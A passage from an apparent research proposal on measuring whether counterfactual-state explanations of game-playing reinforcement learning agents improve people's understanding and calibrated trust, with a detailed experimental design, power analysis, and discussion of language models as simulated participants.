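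Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. The explanations and other aids had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. These studies concern AI advice in general rather than policies, but they give little reason to assume that an explanation that looks helpful will improve reliance.

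Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company produces both a good model and an attractive interface, and users trust the model because of the interface. The model is trustworthy, but users would trust it just as much if it got worse, so their trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

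People may trust an agent because its counterfactual pictures look convincing, but how polished the pictures look depends mainly on the generator rather than on how well the agent plays. These people would trust a worse agent just as much if its pictures were equally good.

Jacovi and colleagues propose testing trust directly by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and then measuring it again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the system. The change has to affect what people are trusting the system to do, which they call the contract. Swapping a normal Space Invaders agent for the one that could not see its ship would be a poor test if the contract were "score well in ordinary play", because the two agents scored almost the same.

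They also argue that trust requires risk. If nothing bad can happen to participants when the agent fails, asking them whether they trust it measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Most of the experiments on policies used simple games, where participants had little to lose beyond a small bonus. A person who can predict an agent also doesn't necessarily trust it. Someone may refuse to use a Pacman agent because they know exactly when it will run into a ghost.

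### When lower reliance is the better result

A made-up example shows how much stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust can differ. An agent makes 100 decisions, and 70 are right. A user accepts or rejects each one without explanations, then studies some explanations and does the same for a comparable set of decisions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 63 | 56 |
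| Wrong decisions accepted | 24 | 9 |
| Right decisions rejected | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 6 | 21 |
| All decisions accepted (reliance) | 87 | 65 |
| Correct choices to accept or reject | 69 | 77 |

Reliance falls from 87 to 65, and the user's stated trust on a questionnaire would probably fall too. If the aim of a study were to increase trust, the explanations would count as a failure, even though the user makes eight more correct choices than before. Without explanations, the user would have done slightly better by accepting everything, with 70 correct choices instead of 69.

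The user improved by getting better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Before the explanations, they accepted 90% of the right decisions and 80% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between them. Afterwards, they accepted 80% of the right decisions and 30% of the wrong ones. If they had only become warier in general, and randomly rejected some of the 87 decisions they used to accept until 65 were left, they would have accepted about 47 right and 18 wrong decisions, and the number of correct choices would have dropped to about 59.

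Comparing how often users accept right and wrong decisions also helps detect unwarranted trust. The interface and picture style are the same in both cases, so a user who relied on them would accept right and wrong decisions equally often.

Whether 77 correct choices are better than 69 depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The user accepts 15 fewer wrong decisions but rejects 7 more right ones. This is an improvement unless rejecting a right decision is more than 15/7, or about 2.1, times as harmful as accepting a wrong one. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, wrongly overriding the brakes could easily be that much worse. Studies should therefore report both kinds of error, since the total number of correct choices can rise even when the mistakes do more harm overall.

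A more detailed measure asks people to decide before they see the system's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) then uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to decide in steps like this.

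Researchers can only use these measures if they know which decisions were right, and games don't come with such labels. They could let the agent play on and see whether it survives the next 50 steps, or compare its move with that of a much stronger player. Both standards will sometimes be wrong, for example when a good move ends badly. In a game with several actions, a user who rightly rejects "left" may then choose something worse, so the number of correct rejections can improve without the results of play improving.

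### Choosing an agent as a measure of trust

If the experiments on counterfactual states measured calibrated trust at all, they did so by asking people which of two agents should play for them. One advantage over a questionnaire is that people make a decision instead of giving an opinion. Another is that the question specifies what the agent is trusted to do, such as score points or survive. An agent that suits one aim may not suit the other, so liking an agent in general isn't enough to choose well. Participants in Huber and colleagues' experiment also took a small risk, since they lost a five-cent bonus if they chose wrongly.

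The main fault is that the choice requires knowledge of both the agent and the game, such as whether surviving longer earns more points. Researchers cannot tell from a wrong choice alone whether the explanation failed or the person misunderstood Pacman. The lack of improvement in that experiment is therefore weak evidence that counterfactuals don't help people decide when to rely on an agent.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of knowledge fairly simply by telling everyone beforehand what each strategy usually earns, or by asking a few questions about the game and comparing people who answered them equally well. They would still need to check that people remember which agent is which, because confusing the agents may have been the problem in the dragon game.

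Asking people to choose between agents also leaves out much of what calibrated trust involves. Participants had to pick one of the two, so they could not say that neither was good enough. They also made one choice for a whole game, although even a good agent handles some situations badly. Jacovi and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but reliably right for certain kinds of input. An explanation that reveals which kinds makes the classifier useful without improving it. Similarly, a person who had learned where in the maze a Pacman agent plays well would let it play there and take over elsewhere, but they could not show this by choosing between two agents.

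## An experiment that could settle the question

No experiment on policies has varied the validity of counterfactual states while keeping their plausibility and proximity the same. The design below would do this and measure whether people understand the agent better and rely on it more sensibly. Its rule for choosing states, its test on unseen cases and its statistics come from published work. The method for making the pictures, the group that reads a plain description of the agent and the backup player in the trust task are new, so they would need a pilot.

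### Four kinds of altered picture

The core of the experiment has four groups, each shown a different kind of altered picture: valid and plausible, valid and implausible, invalid and plausible, or invalid and implausible. Existing generators can't vary one score at a time, so researchers would make the pictures by editing the game.

Suppose Pacman goes left at a junction with a ghost to his right, and the alternative action is "right". The software moves that ghost exactly three squares in every possible way, including into walls, and runs the policy on each result. Every edited state then belongs in one of four cells:

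| | The agent goes right (valid) | The agent still goes left (invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position (plausible) | Ghost three squares further up its corridor | Ghost three squares along another corridor |
| Illegal position (implausible) | Ghost inside a wall three squares away | Ghost inside a different wall three squares away |

All four pictures have the caption "Here the agent would go right", which is true only in the left-hand column. The software moves the ghost in all four frames that the agent receives, which preserves the ghost's motion.

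Moving the same ghost the same distance in every cell keeps proximity equal in a way that people can see. It also keeps the choice of object constant. If the valid pictures moved ghosts and the invalid ones moved cherries, nobody could tell whether the truth of the caption or the choice of object caused a difference in the results.

About 30 people who won't take part in the experiment should first rate how realistic the pictures look, as in Olson and colleagues' study. If they don't find a ghost inside a wall unrealistic, the experiment isn't varying how plausible the pictures look to people.

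Comparing all-valid with all-invalid pictures deliberately exaggerates the differences in validity between real generators. If even this contrast has no effect, an improvement in validity from 0.5 to 0.6 is very unlikely to matter. If it does have an effect, a later experiment could mix true and false captions to measure the effect of smaller improvements.

### Comparison groups

Three more groups see the same original states and actions as the first four, but no counterfactuals:

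- The no-explanation group sees only the original frame and the agent's action.
- The highlights group also sees an outline around the ghost that moves in the other groups' pictures. Those groups see the outline too, so any advantage they have over this group must come from the altered picture and its caption.
- The unrelated-frames group sees a second real frame, picked at random from the same agent's play, with the agent's true action. This is a demanding comparison, because another example of play can be informative and costs almost nothing to produce.

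To check the tasks, an eighth group reads a plain description of each agent, such as "It hunts blue ghosts, and it cannot see ghosts in the top left corner". If this group does no better than the no-explanation group, the tasks can't detect understanding, and a null result for the counterfactuals would mean little. The description should have a large effect, so 50 people are enough.

Every group should see each state for the same fixed time, for example 20 seconds. Olson and colleagues set a minimum time but no maximum. In the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, people who spent longer on the questions were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.325), so the effect of extra time could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. A time limit is less natural than letting people work at their own pace. Because counterfactuals take longer to read than a single frame, the pilot should measure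 how long most people need for them, and the limit should be based on that.

### Showing people false captions

Two of the groups see only false captions, which raises the question of whether it is ethical to deceive them. Participants in Huber and colleagues' experiment probably saw many false captions too, but because the generators were imperfect. In this experiment, the researchers would know that every caption shown to these two groups was false.

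It seems best to ask participants in advance for consent to being shown explanations that may be inaccurate. The researchers can state in the consent form that the study compares accurate and inaccurate explanations, and that participants will learn at the end which kind they saw. This warning will make some people more sceptical than ordinary users, so the experiment may underestimate the harm that false explanations do. But all groups read the same warning, which keeps the comparison fair. Leaving the warning out would be more realistic, but an ethics committee could reasonably ask why that was necessary.

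False captions may also cost participants money if bonuses depend on correct answers. Researchers should top up the bonuses in the groups shown false captions to match the average bonus in the best-paid group.

In the debriefing, the researchers should show participants each false caption beside what the agent really does, explain why the study needed false captions, and let participants withdraw their data. They should also ask participants a few of the questions again, because people can read a correction without changing their minds. The debriefing has to wait until after the delayed retest, or it would give away the answers. Anyone who does not return for the retest should get the debriefing by message.

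Holding false beliefs about a Pacman agent for a week is harmless, but researchers should not use this design with an agent that recommends insulin doses, where false beliefs could cause harm.

### Agents, games and states

The experiment needs more than one game, because a score that predicts understanding in one may not do so in another. The dragon grid world, Pacman and the highway simulator are a reasonable choice. Researchers can define an illegal state in each, such as two cars occupying the same space in the highway simulator. Gyevnar and Towers call grid worlds a necessary first step but want the field to move on to environments closer to real use. All three games are still simple, so the results may not apply to a warehouse robot.

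Each game needs about eight agents, one sound and one flawed for each of four goals. Training 24 agents is practical, since Towers and colleagues trained each of theirs for only 10 million steps. Researchers should check each agent's goal by watching what it pursues, because the rewards alone don't determine it.

The flaw should hardly affect the average score but cause failures in certain situations. Olson and colleagues trained their agents with part of the input hidden, so the agents could learn to compensate. Hiding one corner of the maze only after training would prevent this. If ghosts are rarely in that corner, the average score should barely change, but the agent will make mistakes when one is there. The researchers would keep only pairs of sound and flawed agents whose average scores are within, say, 5% of each other.

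The researchers should choose the states by a fixed rule, as in Huber and colleagues' experiment. They would go down HIGHLIGHTS-Div's ranking of each agent's decisive moments until they had ten states for which all four kinds of picture exist, and report how many states they skipped. If they skipped most of them, the results would apply only to an unusual kind of state.

The alternative action should be one that people might have expected, because a good explanation addresses the alternative the questioner had in mind. To find it, researchers can ask about 50 pilot players what they expect the agent to do in each state, then use the most common answer that differs from the agent's choice.

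The pilot players' expectations can also balance the test. Each agent gets 48 test states from games that participants have not seen. In half of them the agent does what most pilot players expected, and in the other half it does something else, so someone who always gives the common-sense answer will score 50%. This adapts Hase and Bansal's practice of testing people on equal numbers of cases that a model got right and wrong.

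### What participants do

Each participant joins a group at random, plays one of the games for a few minutes, and then studies a sound agent and a flawed agent that have different goals. For each agent, they look at the ten explained states and then do two tasks without explanations. They cannot go back, as Olson and colleagues' participants could not change their first answers or watch the videos again.

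The main task is to predict the next choice of each of the two agents in 12 of its test states, for 24 predictions in total. Naming one main outcome in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever of several outcomes came out best.

The other task measures calibrated trust. Participants see 12 new situations per agent and decide whether the agent or a backup player should play the next 50 steps. The backup is an ordinary program whose average performance they know. The software determines the right answer by playing each situation 200 times with each player and comparing the average results. The agent is the better choice in half of the situations. Participants learn beforehand how each game awards points, and they earn a small bonus that depends on their choices.

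Because the backup takes over, a correct rejection leads to better play on average, which isn't guaranteed when people reject single actions. The measure is

gap = (share accepted when the agent is better) − (share accepted when the backup is better).

A person who trusts the agent more but indiscriminately gets a gap of zero.

Participants give their ratings after the tasks, so that the ratings cannot influence their performance. They should rate their trust in the agent and their trust in the explanations separately, because participants in the world-model study may have confused the two.

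A week later, participants make 24 more predictions about the same agents in new states. An explanation that people forget within a week is of little use to someone who works with an agent every day. The researchers should report how many people in each group fail to return, since a group's average score will be misleadingly high if its least accurate members drop out.

### Analysis

The researchers should publish their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting data, but that isn't enough on its own. Huber and colleagues preregistered their study, yet their exclusion rules affected some groups more than others, and the groups with counterfactuals took an extra quiz. In this experiment, everyone would have to pass the same quiz about the game before being assigned to a group. The main analysis would then include all of them, even those who seemed to answer carelessly.

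Most of the earlier experiments averaged each person's answers and compared the averages. This treats the chosen states and agents as the only ones of interest. A mixed-effects model treats them as samples from a larger set. If p is the probability of a correct answer,

log(p / (1 − p)) = group + person + state + agent,

where the last three terms allow for able people, easy states and predictable agents. The model should also let the effect of the explanation differ between states and between agents. Three games are too few to treat as a sample, so the researchers should report each one separately.

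Six tests would cover the main claims. The first two would compare valid with invalid pictures and plausible with implausible ones. The third would test whether validity matters more when pictures are plausible. The last three would compare the group shown valid, plausible pictures with each of the three comparison groups. The significance level needs a correction for six tests.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to support a claim that there is no meaningful effect when a result isn't significant. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a benefit at least that large and the other to reject a harm at least that large. If both tests succeed, any true effect is probably too small to matter.

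*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero. As an example of how to choose the limit, it gives 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale as the smallest important difference for people with lower back pain, because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better.

There is no such standard for understanding an agent, but a limit of 0.3 standard deviations is a reasonable proposal. If people's scores have a standard deviation of three answers, the limit is about one more correct prediction out of 24, and a smaller gain would hardly justify building a generator. An effect can be statistically significant and still fall within the limits, which would mean the explanation helps too little to matter.

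### How many people

For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

| Difference to detect (d) | People per group | Extra correct answers out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
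| 0.7 | 32 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 0.6 |

Huber and colleagues planned for an effect size (d) of 0.7 and needed only 28 people per group, partly because their tests were one-tailed. RACCER's advantage over GANterfactual-RL in predicting actions corresponds to a d of roughly 0.4, but small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effects, so planning for 0.3 is safer.

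These numbers assume that only people vary. If the benefit of an explanation also varies between states and agents, the variance of the difference between two groups is roughly

2/n + τ_s²/m + τ_a²/k,

where m is the number of test states, k is the number of agents, and τ_s and τ_a are the standard deviations of the benefit across states and agents, all in units of the standard deviation of people's scores. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term.

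If τ_s is 0.5 and everyone sees the same 24 test states, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 with 174 people per group falls from 80% to 53%. Drawing each person's 24 states from the full pool of 1,152 brings it back to 79%. The number of agents matters even more. If τ_a is 0.3, an experiment with 350 people per group has an 86% chance of detecting the difference with 24 agents, but only a 26% chance with two, the number in the RACCER experiment.

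The psychology paper *Close to the same* shows a similar loss of power. It calculates that 350 people and 26 stimuli give 78% power to detect an effect of 0.62, while its ordinary t-test calculation, which ignores variation between stimuli, gives 100%.

Nobody knows how large τ_s and τ_a are for explanations of policies. By default, the calculation in *Close to the same* attributes 10% of the total variance to differences between stimuli in the size of the effect. In the worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, these differences make up only 0.06%. A pilot is the best way to find out. *For Better or Worse* (2023), a later experiment with the Alien Zoo game, took its estimates from openly available data on the same game. It excluded anyone who had played in an earlier study, which would be sensible here too.

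In the two-by-two part, researchers can pool the plausible and implausible groups to test whether validity matters overall, so 87 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3. But testing whether validity matters more for plausible pictures takes about 348 people per group if the effect of validity is 0.3 larger for those pictures, and about 1,400 if it is only 0.15 larger. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* warns that many psychologists may be unaware of how many people such tests can require.

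Even a significant interaction can be hard to interpret. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* notes that an interaction smaller than both main effects may just reflect a scale that does not rise evenly with what it measures. For example, if valid and plausible pictures bring people close to a perfect score, the score has little room to show both benefits. The overall effects of validity and plausibility should therefore carry more weight than the interaction.

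A reasonable size is 350 people in each of the seven main groups and 50 who read the plain description, or 2,500 in total. This is also enough for the equivalence tests, which need about 190 per group by the simple calculation. However, the 86% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups falls to about two-thirds with a strict correction for six comparisons. Payments would come to £20,000 before fees, at £8 per person for about 35 minutes and a short retest. That is far more than any of the experiments on policies seems to have paid, but modest for a question that affects how the field evaluates its methods.

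The researchers could also start with 1,100 people and compare the valid and plausible pictures with no explanation, unrelated frames and the plain description. If the best possible pictures are no better than no explanation, there is little point in testing which score makes them better.

### What each result would mean

A side study with pictures from existing generators is needed to test the link between score and explanation quality, because the researchers make every change visible in the four kinds of picture. People would say which object changed and how, and the researchers would then make the change they described in the game to see whether the agent's action changes. A picture would pass if people identify a change that alters the agent's action.

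| Link | Results that would support it | Results that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From score to explanation quality | Generated pictures with better scores pass more often | Pictures pass about equally often whatever their scores |
| From explanation quality to understanding | Valid, plausible pictures improve predictions more than no explanation, highlights or unrelated frames | Predictions are equivalent to those with no explanation, while the plain description clearly helps |
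| From understanding to calibrated trust | Groups that predict better also have a larger gap between right and wrong acceptances | Predictions improve but the gap is equivalent, while the plain description widens it |

Some results would fall in between. If valid pictures help more than no explanation but no more than highlights, people are learning which object matters and nothing more from the altered state. If valid pictures help no more than unrelated frames, a developer could show more examples of play instead. If only validity matters, developers should check every caption and stop competing to make the pictures more plausible.

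If false captions raise stated trust as much as true ones do, the explanations are persuading people without informing them. The delayed retest could reverse a conclusion, for example if the counterfactual groups score higher on the first test but not a week later.

Evidence for the last link would be weaker than for the others, because the experiment does not assign understanding at random. An explanation might improve performance on both tasks without one improvement causing the other, for instance by making people more careful. The plain-description group helps with this problem because its members are given the knowledge directly.

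### Lay participants and developers

Most participants would have to be members of the public, because researchers cannot easily recruit 2,500 developers. But an explanation can suit one audience and not another. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of an explanation designed for debugging, which may help a researcher without helping end users calibrate their trust.

Towers and colleagues tried to predict people's accuracy from their age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and Ms. Pacman. Together these explained 22% of the variation, which is not negligible, though the paper concludes that no characteristic predicted performance. The participants were also drawn from the public, so the result is weak evidence about people who train agents for a living.

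A separate study could give 32 developers valid, plausible pictures and another 32 no explanation. It could detect only a large effect, with an effect size of about 0.7. It would be even worse at showing that developers benefit more than the public, because their benefit would have to exceed the public's by about 0.7 too. Developers should also try to diagnose the flaw with the explanations still on screen, as they would at work. A further group could edit the game and run the agent themselves. If they find the flaw faster that way, developers may not need a counterfactual generator.

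A newer risk of recruiting the public online is that participants will ask a chatbot for the answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. The share involving any AI could be higher, since most of these people also used other AI services.

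At 1%, the effect on the results would be tiny. But Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions, and 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers by their record across studies. The vetting should happen before people join a group, so that it affects every group equally.

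### Language models as simulated participants

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues used seven language models in place of human participants. They repeated an experiment on counterfactual and causal explanations in which people rated explanations for 16 cases, then made predictions for 16 new cases without explanations. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and whether it could see its earlier answers.

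Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether 14 models ranked explanations in the same order as people had in five earlier experiments. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). In the experiment closest to this design, people learned from counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither, then made predictions for new cases. Eight of the 14 models put the three groups in the same order as people had.

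This is better than chance, since a random order of three groups would be exactly right one time in six. But a random order would give a positive correlation half the time, so the mostly positive results are less impressive than they look. In another experiment, on improving a classifier, two of the models that had ranked the learning groups perfectly got a correlation of −0.5. None of the five experiments was about a reinforcement learning policy.

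Kenny and colleagues compare the models to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if both are wrong by about the same amount. The order is safe when

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|,

where e₁ and e₂ are the model's errors for the two explanations and h₁ and h₂ are people's true average scores. In the proposed experiment, the scores might differ by one answer in 24, or about 4 percentage points. The model's errors would then have to agree to within 4 points, and the only way to check is to test people.

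Simulated participants are especially unsuited to showing that an explanation does not help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of simulated participants with 156 published experiments. The simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A simulated version of this experiment could therefore easily show a benefit from counterfactuals that people do not get.

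Simulations also cannot set the sample size, because *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that LLMs can recover the direction of an effect but not reliably its size. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reviews research that found LLMs' answers also depend on the persona in the prompt, the wording, the order of the options and the response format.

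Language models are still useful for a pilot. A model can work through every version of the questionnaire overnight and reveal ambiguous instructions or questions that it can answer without seeing an explanation. If it predicts Pacman's moves well from the test frames alone, people who know the game may be able to as well. Hullman and colleagues consider this kind of exploratory use reasonable, and Kenny and colleagues don't expect their method to replace human studies.

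A much simpler program can check whether the explanations contain enough information. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), researchers trained an algorithm on explanations and tested it on a task that required counterfactual reasoning. With one type of explanation, it was right 93% of the time after four examples, while with two others it stayed at 65% or below after 1,000. People also did best with the first type, scoring 69%, compared with 41% and 46% with the other two, though each group had only 20 people. In this experiment, researchers could train a small classifier on the same ten explained states that participants study. If it predicts the agent's moves no better with the counterfactuals than without them, people may struggle too, and the researchers should reconsider the explanations before paying 2,500 participants.

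Hullman and colleagues also describe a way to use simulated answers in the main analysis, called statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the estimate of a group's average score is

average simulated score + average (human score − simulated score),

where the first average comes from a large number of simulated participants and the second from a smaller set of cases that both people and the model have answered. The second term corrects the model's average error, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the people are a fair sample. If the pilot shows that a model tracks people's answers closely, this could reduce the number of participants needed. If it doesn't, the researchers lose very little by leaving the simulated answers out.
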